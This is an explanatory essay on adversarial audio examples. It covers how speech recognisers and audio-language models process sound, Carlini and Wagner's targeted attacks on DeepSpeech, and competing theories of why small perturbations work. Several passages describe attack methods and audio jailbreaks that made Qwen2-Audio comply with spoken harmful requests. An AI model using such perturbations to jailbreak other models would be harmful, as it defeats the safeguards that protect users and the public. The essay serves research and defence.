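# Why adversarial audio examples work and why their effects are hard to explain

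## What an adversarial audio example is and what explaining one would require

An adversarial audio example is a recording that someone has deliberately altered, usually so slightly that people notice little or nothing, and that makes a speech or audio model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. In 2013, before the idea was applied to sound, two research groups independently found a way to compute such alterations from a model's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input changes the output. One of the groups, working on image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial example", according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

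Adversarial audio mostly targets speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and audio-language models, which are language models that accept sound as well as text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts the error rate of strong recognisers at around 2% of words for English read aloud. Yet a recogniser this accurate can output a sentence nobody spoke when the right faint noise is added to the recording. An attacker who has the model's weights can usually compute that noise. Explaining why the noise has this effect is much harder, and it helps to know first how a model processes sound.

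### One second of speech, from samples to text

At the usual rate of 16 kHz, one second of speech is a list of 16,000 numbers, or samples, each a reading of air pressure on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is full volume. Most recognisers do not pass this list straight to a neural network. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI whose encoder also serves inside other systems, first turns it into a spectrogram: a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) gives the recipe. Whisper cuts the signal into frames of 25 ms (400 samples) and starts a new frame every 10 ms, so neighbouring frames overlap and a second of speech yields 100 of them. A Fourier transform splits each frame into its component frequencies and gives a magnitude and a phase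 for each, the phase being the point in its cycle at which the wave stands. Whisper squares the magnitude and drops the phase. A set of 80 triangular filters then pools the result into bands, and a logarithm compresses the range:

F_n(m) = log Σ_k H_n(k) · |DFT{x_m}(k)|²

Here x_m is the m-th frame, k runs over frequencies, and H_n(k) is the weight of frequency k in band n. The bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), which imitates human pitch perception by being finer at low frequencies than at high ones. About 28 of the 80 bands therefore lie below 1,000 Hz, which is only an eighth of the range up to 8,000 Hz. The second of speech is now a table of 8,000 numbers. Older recognisers often condensed each frame further, into a few dozen cepstral coefficients that describe the overall shape of its spectrum.

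The layers after this front end are learned in training. In Whisper, convolutional layers combine three neighbouring frames at a time and shorten the sequence. An encoder then computes a vector for each position and can use information from every other position, earlier or later. A decoder produces the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) writes the probability of a text y, given the encoder's output c, as a product over its tokens: P(y|c) = ∏ P(y_t | y_<t ; c). Each token therefore depends on the sound and on all the tokens before it.

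Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used an earlier recogniser, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. It divides audio into 50 frames a second, and for each frame a recurrent network (one that carries a state from frame to frame) outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols (the letters, a space and a blank). Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "h e e _ l l _ l o" becomes "hello". Many symbol sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities. One second of sound allows 28⁵⁰ sequences, a 73-digit number, so the decoder approximates the most likely phrase, either by taking the most likely symbol in every frame (greedy decoding) or by following several candidates at once (beam search).

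An audio-language model processes sound in a similar way at first, but it outputs an answer instead of a transcript. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, Qwen2-Audio. A Whisper encoder takes in a 128-band spectrogram, a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model uses, and the language model's 32 layers process those vectors to produce the answer. Because the output is an answer, an attacker can target the model's behaviour, for instance by making it comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

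Other audio-language models handle sound differently. The audio model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) compresses each second of audio into 12.5 vectors. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that receives 40 discrete tokens a second from an inventory of 4,096, so a perturbation has no effect on it unless it changes at least one token. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model with no audio encoder, which receives the raw signal almost directly. An explanation that refers to a particular encoder layer in one of these models may not apply to another.

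### The attacker's problem in one line

Write x for the original recording and δ for the perturbation, the signal that the attacker adds to it, so that the model receives x + δ. Write ε for the perturbation limit, the largest change allowed to any one sample, and t for the output that the attacker wants. The problem is then:

maximise P(t | x + δ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack has no t, and the attacker only tries to make the correct output unlikely. Untargeted attacks matter less for speech than for images because, as Carlini and Wagner remark, a transcript with one misspelt word is of little use to an adversary.

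How the attacker searches for δ depends on their access to the model. In the white-box case, the attacker has the weights, so they can calculate whether raising or lowering each sample makes t more likely, and they repeat small corrections thousands of times. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit recordings and observe the output, or build δ on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. NIST also recognises an intermediate case, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) showed early on that black-box access can be enough. Its attack on a speech classifier produced the chosen label in 87% of attempts by changing only the lowest-order bits of some samples. However, a classifier picks one label from a fixed set, which is a much simpler task than transcribing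 a sentence.

Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.01. In decibels that is 20 · log₁₀(0.01 / 1) = −40, or 40 dB below full scale. In a 16-bit file, it allows each sample to move by about 328 steps out of 32,768. But this limit is relative to full scale, not to the speech, so if a speaker's loudest sample reaches only 0.1, a perturbation at the limit is just 20 dB below the voice. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by measuring the loudest sample of δ against the loudest sample of x, so their decibel figures are not directly comparable with a limit of 40 dB below full scale. Neither measure determines whether people hear a perturbation. A vowel can hide one that would be obvious in a pause through auditory masking, in which a louder sound makes a quieter one near it inaudible.

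### DeepSpeech in 2018

Before Carlini and Wagner, attackers could synthesise strange noises that a recogniser took for commands, or could push a transcript towards a phrase that sounded similar. Carlini and Wagner showed that a white-box attacker could alter an existing recording so that the recogniser transcribed it as any phrase the attacker chose. They used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of read speech, and randomly chose ten wrong transcripts as targets for each. In all 1,000 attempts, the output matched the target letter for letter. In one example from their slides, DeepSpeech transcribes the original clip as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" and the altered clip as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

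The mean distortion was −31 dB, which puts the loudest sample of the perturbation at about 2.8% of the loudest sample of the recording. The paper's claim of over 99.9% similarity comes without a definition, but it fits the square of that ratio, 0.08%. The spread matters as much as the mean. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB, about 0.6% of the peak, to −15 dB, about 18%, and a change of 18% is hardly slight. Carlini and Wagner also varied the task:

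| Attacker's goal | Mean distortion |
| --- | --- |
| Any chosen phrase, starting from speech | −31 dB |
| The same, but only against greedy decoding | −38 dB |
| Music transcribed as a chosen phrase | −20 dB |
| Text at 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB |
| Speech transcribed as silence | below −45 dB |

Deleting speech takes less distortion than creating it. Carlini and Wagner also noticed that longer recordings were easier to turn into a given phrase. They suggested that a long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a remainder that nearly matches the target, whereas in a short recording any new characters have to come from the perturbation alone. This explains a small part of why the attacks work, and it came from comparing how much distortion different attacks needed, without examining the inside of the network.

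The attack needed full access to the model, and it worked only when the file went straight into the recogniser, not when the clip was played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Random noise too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording also destroyed the effect. Making the perturbation withstand such noise meant making it about 10 dB louder, and withstanding MP3 compression took about 15 dB. Carlini and Wagner judged the changes nearly inaudible, but they invited readers to listen and did not run a listening test. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily pick out the perturbations of existing targeted attacks. They shaped δ to exploit masking, confirmed with listeners that it was effectively imperceptible, and still made the recogniser output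 every target sentence. For playback over the air, they got only as far as perturbations that survived simulated rooms.

DeepSpeech is long outdated, but adversarial audio still works on newer models. Chen and colleagues gave 520 spoken harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio. An automatic judge counted 0.8% of the clean recordings and 76.7% of the perturbed ones as successful attacks. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that changing only the sound achieved success rates of up to 96% against models that take video, sound and text together.

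### Three questions that share one wording

Someone who asks why the attack works on the clip about the big table could be asking one of three questions. The first is why any faint signal exists that makes the model transcribe this sentence as Dickens. The answer lies in the trained model and its training data, and it should hold for thousands of other clips as well. The second is why this particular δ gives Dickens and not some other text. The answer has to describe what one waveform contains, at which moments and frequencies, and how those parts lead to these words. The third is which steps inside the model carry the effect from an altered spectrogram to altered letters.

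The attack works because an optimiser adjusted δ until the output matched the target phrase, but this explains only how δ was produced, not what it does. The same explanation would apply equally to any other perturbation and phrase, so it doesn't settle the three questions.

A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. Markert, a researcher at Fraunhofer AISEC, lists the usual explanations for adversarial examples in speech: the network fits its training data too closely or too loosely, or it learns attributes of the data that people cannot perceive. Even if one of these is correct, an engineer still wouldn't know which part of δ removed the word "table". Conversely, someone could trace the attack through every layer of DeepSpeech without learning whether the next recogniser will have the same weakness.

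### What would count as an answer

A theory of why such inputs exist gains support when it correctly predicts something that could have turned out otherwise, such as which models need larger perturbations or which change in training makes the attack harder. Carlini and Wagner ran one test of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, mainly from images, that adversarial examples work because networks respond almost linearly to small changes. If that explanation were complete, one step in the direction of the gradient should be enough. On DeepSpeech, a single step could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss, which measures the distance from the target, fell at first and then levelled off. So the simplest linear account failed for targeted attacks on that recogniser, though a weaker form may survive.

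The natural test for a particular perturbation δ is to change part of it, leave the speech alone, and see what happens to the output. Chen and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency, which people easily confuse. A frequency band of δ is necessary to the extent that the attack's success rate falls when they remove it, and sufficient to the extent that the attack still works when they keep only that band. A band can be necessary without being sufficient. A full explanation would also let researchers predict which edit to δ would change one word of the output to another specified word, and they would test the prediction by making the edit.

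Claims about what happens inside the model also need to be tested by intervention, though much of the available evidence is weaker than that. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict properties of speech from the internal values of Gemma 4 12B. The classifiers could barely identify the speech sound where the signal enters the model (a score of 0.04 out of 1, across 57 sounds) and did best at layer 11 of 48 (0.65). The researchers rightly call this a descriptive map, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use. Showing that the model uses the information requires changing the internal values. In activation patching, a researcher replaces values from one run with those from another, for example by putting values from the clean recording into the run on the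 perturbed one, and checks whether the output changes. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) reports a related intervention on ordinary audio. It uses silence as the comparison and changes the processing in selected layers, which raised accuracy on a test of audio understanding by up to 8 percentage points. This is evidence that those layers carry some of the sound's influence on the answer.

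Explanations that take the form of a picture or a label need to be checked. An attribution map, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, can look convincing but mean little. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) describes small perturbations that distorted the maps of models that tell real from fake audio, without changing the models' classifications. *AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) examines single neurons in audio-language models, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers separated this mixed activity into cleaner features and named each feature from the clips that activated it most. To check the names, people judged whether they fitted, and the researchers steered the model by changing the features' strength. An explanation of an adversarial perturbation should pass both kinds of check. So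 far the second, which requires the model's behaviour to change as the explanation predicts, is more demanding.

### Why sound is harder to inspect than images

Audio clips are harder to compare than images. An investigator can view an original image, the altered version and the magnified difference side by side, but ten seconds of audio take ten seconds to hear, and comparing two clips means remembering one while listening to the other. Drawing the waveform does not help much. When Carlini and Wagner overlaid an original and an altered version at −30 dB, the two lines were almost indistinguishable. A spectrogram shows more, but few people can read words from one, so even a visible difference has no obvious meaning.

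The output is also harder to specify. An image classifier typically returns one label, but a speech recogniser returns a sequence, so "why this output?" has to be answered for each word. In DeepSpeech, the phrase does not even have a unique timing, because many alignments of letters to audio frames produce the same text.

An image classifier usually starts from the same pixels that a person sees, but most audio models start from band energies, which discard phase. The effect of δ on those energies depends on how its waves line up with those of the speech. Suppose that at some frequency the speech has magnitude 1 and the perturbation 0.1. The combined power can be anything from 0.81 (the waves oppose each other) to 1.21 (they coincide), so shifting the same δ by a few samples may make it raise a band that it lowered before. Where the speech is nearly silent, with a magnitude of 0.01, the same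 perturbation multiplies the power by about 100, which becomes a large change after the logarithm is taken. A spectrogram of δ alone is therefore a poor guide to what the model receives. Gemma 4 12B is an exception because, as Rahul and colleagues describe, it passes frames of 640 raw samples through a linear projection without computing a spectrogram, so later layers can still use phase.

The part of δ that causes a wrong word may also be far from that word in the recording. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and its encoder lets every position influence every other, so a change two seconds in can alter a word twenty seconds in. The decoder spreads effects further, because one changed token shifts the probabilities of all later tokens, even if the rest of the recording is untouched.

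## Theories of why small perturbations change a model's output

Most theories of adversarial examples concern why a faint signal can change a model's output at all. They are less useful for explaining why a particular signal produces a particular sentence. Researchers developed nearly all of them on image classifiers, so they may not hold for speech recognisers, and few people have tested whether they do.

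### Many small changes that add up

When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up the question, the usual suspect was the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. They argued the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for a recording x is w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Adding a perturbation δ gives

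w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

and the score changes by w·δ. Each sample may move by at most ε. The attacker gets the most out of sample i by moving it the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign, δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which contributes ε|wᵢ|. Over all samples the change is

w·δ = ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

Suppose a model scores one second of sound, 16,000 samples, with weights that all have the same size m but differ in sign. A perturbation δ changes every sample by ε = 0.001, which is 60 dB below full scale. If the signs of δ match the signs of the weights, the score changes by 0.001 · 16,000 · m = 16m. If the signs of δ are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is 0.001 · √16,000 · m, or about 0.13m. The aligned perturbation therefore has √16,000 ≈ 126 times the typical effect of the random one, although both change each sample by the same amount.

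The speech itself may affect the output no more than random noise of the same amplitude. Speech with a typical sample size of 0.1, whose signs have no relation to the weights, contributes about 0.1 · 126m ≈ 13m, less than a perturbation with a hundredth of its amplitude. This is a worst case, since a trained model's weights line up with speech to some extent, but it shows how a quiet signal can affect the output more than a loud one. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography".

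For a non-linear network, the gradient takes the place of w. If the network is nearly linear around x, one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient should be close to the best possible attack. This is the fast gradient sign method. It was tested on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the perturbed images. In the corresponding test on all ten digits, a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

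Applied to sound, the argument yields testable predictions. Random noise at the attack's level should be almost harmless, and one gradient step should be enough for an attack. Longer recordings should also be easier to attack, because the sum of aligned changes grows with n, while the sum of random changes grows only with √n. Carlini and Wagner found that longer recordings were easier to turn into a given phrase, and that each extra character in the phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion. But the result for longer recordings fits equally well with a different explanation, that they contain more sounds to reuse. Padding a clip with silence would help distinguish the two explanations, because it adds samples without adding speech.

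### Where speech models strain the linear argument

The first difficulty comes before the network, in the logarithm of the spectrogram. At a single frequency, write the speech's Fourier value as the complex number S and the perturbation's as D. The change in log power is

log|S + D|² − log|S|² ≈ 2 · Re(D/S)

where Re(D/S) measures how far the perturbation's wave lines up with the speech's. The right-hand side is the linear approximation, and it needs D to be small compared with S. With magnitudes of 1 for the speech and 0.1 for the perturbation, it gives changes between −0.20 and +0.20, and the true extremes are −0.21 and +0.19. In a near-silent spot where the speech has magnitude 0.01, it gives anything from −20 to +20. The true change there lies between +4.4 and +4.8 whatever the phase. So in pauses and quiet bands the linear approximation can get even the sign wrong.

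Later layers are also nonlinear. The LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, has gates that multiply one input-dependent value by another. Attention layers similarly average values from different positions, using weights that also depend on the input. But Goodfellow and colleagues listed LSTMs among the networks that engineers deliberately design to behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Carlini and Wagner could not make DeepSpeech produce a chosen phrase with a single gradient step, and they attributed this partly to its LSTM layers and partly to the cepstral features. Both claims could be right, because one LSTM step may be close to linear even if a chain of several hundred is not.

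*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that fast gradient sign perturbations drove a recogniser's word error rate up to 90%. The linear account therefore explains untargeted attacks on speech, which aim only to spoil the transcript, reasonably well. Targeted attacks, which aim to produce a sentence the attacker chose, recompute the gradient thousands of times, so they only require the model to be roughly linear over each tiny step. This is a much weaker claim than the original one, and it doesn't explain why so many steps so reliably lead to the attacker's sentence.

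### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The linear argument treats the weights as given. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked why training would produce weights that make a model so sensitive, and found the answer in the data. Their definitions apply to a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

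E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model make correct predictions on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the correct output by adding a small perturbation δ. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

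To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to any person:

1. Take an image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier labels it a cat.
3. Store the image, which still looks like a dog, under the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

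If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photo collection, it reached 87.9%. In a harder variant, a fixed rule set the new label from the old one, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then consistently learn the wrong labels and fail on normal images. The new classifier still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that go with the new labels in ordinary photographs.

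In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed examples with their correct labels. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly robust, even though its training included no adversarial examples. Some of the weakness therefore comes from the data rather than the training procedure.

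### How much of an attack is a feature

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counter-example by Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial images from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. Such perturbations are bugs that exploit a quirk of one model and contain no pattern that generalises. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but claim that useful non-robust features also exist and that models will stay vulnerable as long as training lets them use such features.

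Researchers still dispute how much of the effect comes from features and how much from bugs, and there may be no single answer. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) describes repeating the mislabelling experiment with perturbations from different source networks. The accuracy that a new classifier gained from them varied even with how long the source network had trained. So the same attack method can produce more feature-like or more bug-like perturbations depending on the model it targets.

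Non-robust features could be artefacts of a dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or they could be small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this by combining the two constructions above. They trained classifiers on mislabelled adversarial images, where only non-robust features help, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be at chance. On CIFAR-10 it was 21% to 23% with randomly chosen labels, about twice chance. With labels changed by a fixed rule, the stricter control, it was only 11% to 14%, which is weak evidence. The evidence was stronger on a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, where accuracy was 22% to 24% even under the stricter control, compared with 11% for chance.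 At least some non-robust features are therefore entangled with the patterns that people use.

In speech, a non-robust feature might be the brief, faint burst of noise that helps to tell a "t" from a "p". If recognisers rely on such details, a recogniser trained on adversarial recordings labelled with the attacker's text should learn something about ordinary speech. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, so non-robust features remain a plausible but untested explanation for speech. The experiment would be easiest to run on a classifier of single spoken commands, because a whole sentence can line up with the audio in so many ways that a failure to learn would be hard to interpret. The definition of a non-robust feature would also need a limit on δ that reflects what listeners notice, because changes of the same size are not equally audible throughout a recording.

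### A recogniser that keeps only slow variation

One guess about speech is that the exploitable patterns lie in fast variation of the signal. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, noted that adversarial perturbations often lie at high frequencies, so they removed fast changes before the sound reached the recogniser. One of their two filters simply cuts frequencies above 7 kHz. The other, slow feature analysis, searches for a function of the input whose value y(t) changes as little as possible over time:

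minimise ⟨ẏ²⟩ subject to ⟨y⟩ = 0 and ⟨y²⟩ = 1

The angle brackets are averages over time and ẏ is the rate of change. The condition on ⟨y²⟩ rules out a constant, which never changes but carries no information. Pizarro and colleagues built their candidate functions from pairs of neighbouring samples, their squares and their product. "Slow" therefore means changing little from one sample to the next, which has little to do with the slow rhythm of syllables. The result is probably close to a running average.

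They tested small recognisers for spoken digits on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings and averaged the results over five training runs. The attacker's target texts were random strings of one to five digits. The last column below shows errors measured against the target text, so a high number means the attack failed.

| Filter, in training and in use | Word errors on clean speech | Word errors against the attacker's text |
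| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79% | 10.5% |
| Cut above 7 kHz | 0.80% | 44.3% |
| Slow feature analysis | 2.28% | 43.5% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.1% |

With both filters, the attack almost never made the model output the attacker's words, but the model made nearly three times as many errors on clean speech. The frequency cut alone added almost no errors on clean speech. These results are weaker evidence about causes than they appear, because Pizarro and colleagues also tested models that had trained on filtered speech but received the attacked recordings unfiltered. Those models were about as vulnerable as the baseline, with errors between 10.0% and 12.7%, so what they had learned from slow features gave them no protection. The protection came from the filter itself, which presumably damaged the perturbation before it reached the network, much as MP3 compression damaged Carlini and Wagner's.

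In one example from Pizarro and colleagues, the speaker says "five seven" and the recogniser transcribes the attacked clip as "eight six five". After either filter is applied, it outputs "five five", so the attack fails but the transcript is still wrong. Pizarro and colleagues left larger vocabularies and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker allows for the filter, to future work. They also did not state which norm they used for their perturbation limit of 0.5, so the limit is hard to compare with those in other work.

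The frequency cut is relevant to the dispute over bugs and features. Removing everything above 7 kHz disrupted many of the attacks but left clean accuracy unchanged. For these digits, then, the band held either no useful features or only ones that duplicated information at lower frequencies. At least part of what those perturbations exploited seems not to have helped the recogniser, which is closer to a bug.

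### Errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made no assumption about features. They asked how far away the nearest misclassified input must be, given that classifiers make some mistakes on noisy inputs.

Imagine the input x as a point in a space with one dimension per sample, and suppose that a flat boundary at distance d separates the inputs that the model gets right from those that it gets wrong. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds d. Writing μ for the error rate and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore

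d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The distance to the nearest error does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but noise typically moves an input by about σ√n, which grows with n. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a model with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at distance 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy image is at distance 5.54, more than 20 times as far. A model that occasionally errs under heavy noise must therefore also err under a much smaller perturbation in the right direction.

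A second of speech sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 dimensions, so the gap between the nearest error and a typical noisy copy should be wider than for inputs with fewer dimensions. If white noise makes a recogniser wrong on 1% of noisy copies of a clip, the flat-boundary formula predicts that the nearest error is 54 times closer to the clip than a typical noisy copy is. The perturbation that reaches this error, if spread evenly over the samples, is about 35 dB quieter than the noise.

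Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but for most test images, the closest error that Ford and colleagues found was near the distance the formula predicted. For a photograph of a panda, noise at σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same picture found a different error at only 0.024, so the noise rate for one wrong label is little help in predicting how close other errors are.

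Noise often causes wrong transcripts but rarely produces a specific sentence, which is what an attacker usually wants. For this case, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues use, is more helpful than the flat boundary because it holds for a set of any shape. If noisy copies of a recording fall into some set with probability μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of the set. Suppose the set is all signals that a recogniser transcribes as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and noise produces one with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound is then 21σ, while the noise moves a one-second recording by 126σ. A perturbation about 15 dB quieter than the noise could therefore make the recogniser transcribe a typical noisy copy as the Dickens sentence. The probability is invented for illustration and too small to measure, and the guarantee covers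 noisy copies of a clip, not the clean clip. Still, the example shows that in this many dimensions, a small perturbation can produce an output that random noise would almost never produce.

The geometry could also explain why weak random noise so easily broke Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. Their attack kept making δ quieter as long as the output still matched the target phrase, so the result is barely on the attacker's side of the boundary. Small random changes will push it back about half the time. A whole phrase rarely survives the noise, because it has to stay on the attacker's side of many boundaries at once, at least one for each letter.

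### Noise training on four speech recognisers

If a model's errors on noisy inputs and its adversarial errors have the same geometry, training that reduces one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found this for images, both when they trained on noise and when they trained on adversarial examples. An earlier result from Goodfellow and colleagues seemed to conflict with this. Their digit classifier's error rate under attack was 89.4% with ordinary training, 86% to 90% with training on random noise, and 17.9% with adversarial training. The difference between the two studies is probably due to the size of the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues added noise no larger than the attack at each pixel, and because a digit image has 784 dimensions, such noise moves it only 1/28 as far in the attack's direction as the attack does. Ford and colleagues used noise large enough to push images across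 the model's decision boundary.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, studied the question in speech recognition. They trained each of four recognisers in three ways: on clean speech, on speech with its speed varied by 5%, and on speech with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They then attacked each model with Carlini and Wagner's method, using 300 recordings per model. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for clean training and the figure after it is for training with all three changes. The last column gives the perturbation's peak level relative to the speech's, so a number closer to zero means that the attack needed a louder perturbation.

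| Recogniser | Word errors on noisy speech | Attack's success rate | Perturbation level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | −35.4 → −35.4 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | −27.2 → −23.9 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | −42.0 → −37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | −56.3 → −54.9 dB |

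The table shows that noise training helped against attacks in the two recognisers whose errors on noisy speech it clearly reduced. Attacking those two required a perturbation 3 to 4 dB louder. In the other two, noise training did not much change either the errors on noisy speech or the loudness an attack required. Within each architecture, this is roughly the pattern Ford and colleagues would expect. It supports a narrower claim than Pizzi and colleagues' conclusion that noise training improves adversarial robustness.

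The pattern does not hold between architectures. The wav2vec model made by far the fewest errors in noise, yet the attack succeeded on it every time and with quieter perturbations than on the first sequence-to-sequence model. When only the speed of wav2vec's training speech was varied, the attack needed perturbations almost 6 dB louder (−29.6 dB), but adding noise to the training removed that gain. The geometry does not explain this. It may be chance, since the table has only one trained model per combination. The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise, while the noise used here consisted of real recordings and echoes.

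Training on adversarial examples seems to help speech recognisers with noise. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, added fast gradient sign examples to the training data and report better recognition under noise and with different microphones and channels. Combined with a second training technique, the method cut word errors on one standard test by a relative 23%. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* reports only a slight gain against white noise, while word errors under attack fell from as much as 90% to 55%. Errors on ordinary speech also fell, from 18.3% to 16.5%, so the extra training data may simply have made the recogniser better overall.

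### More features than dimensions

The most recent theory places the cause in how networks store information. A layer with d units can hold d features in directions at right angles to one another, and then reading one feature doesn't disturb the rest. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading out feature j gives

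aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

Interference is the sum of the contributions that other features make to a target feature because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes the target in the desired direction. If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 400 · 0.05 · 0.05 = 1 to the target, although each contributes only 0.0025. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same kind of sum, but here it occurs inside the network, with the overlaps as weights.

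*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

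In ResNet18, a real image network, the researchers could not change superposition or measure it directly. As a proxy, they measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, could reconstruct the network's internal values. Reconstruction was more accurate for robust versions of the network, as the theory predicts. An iterative attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 on clean images to 351, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The comparison did not include randomly noisy images as a control, so it can't show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

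*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards predicting the attack. In a small linear network with known features, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions of the two classes. The perturbations an ordinary attack found matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had enough dimensions to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

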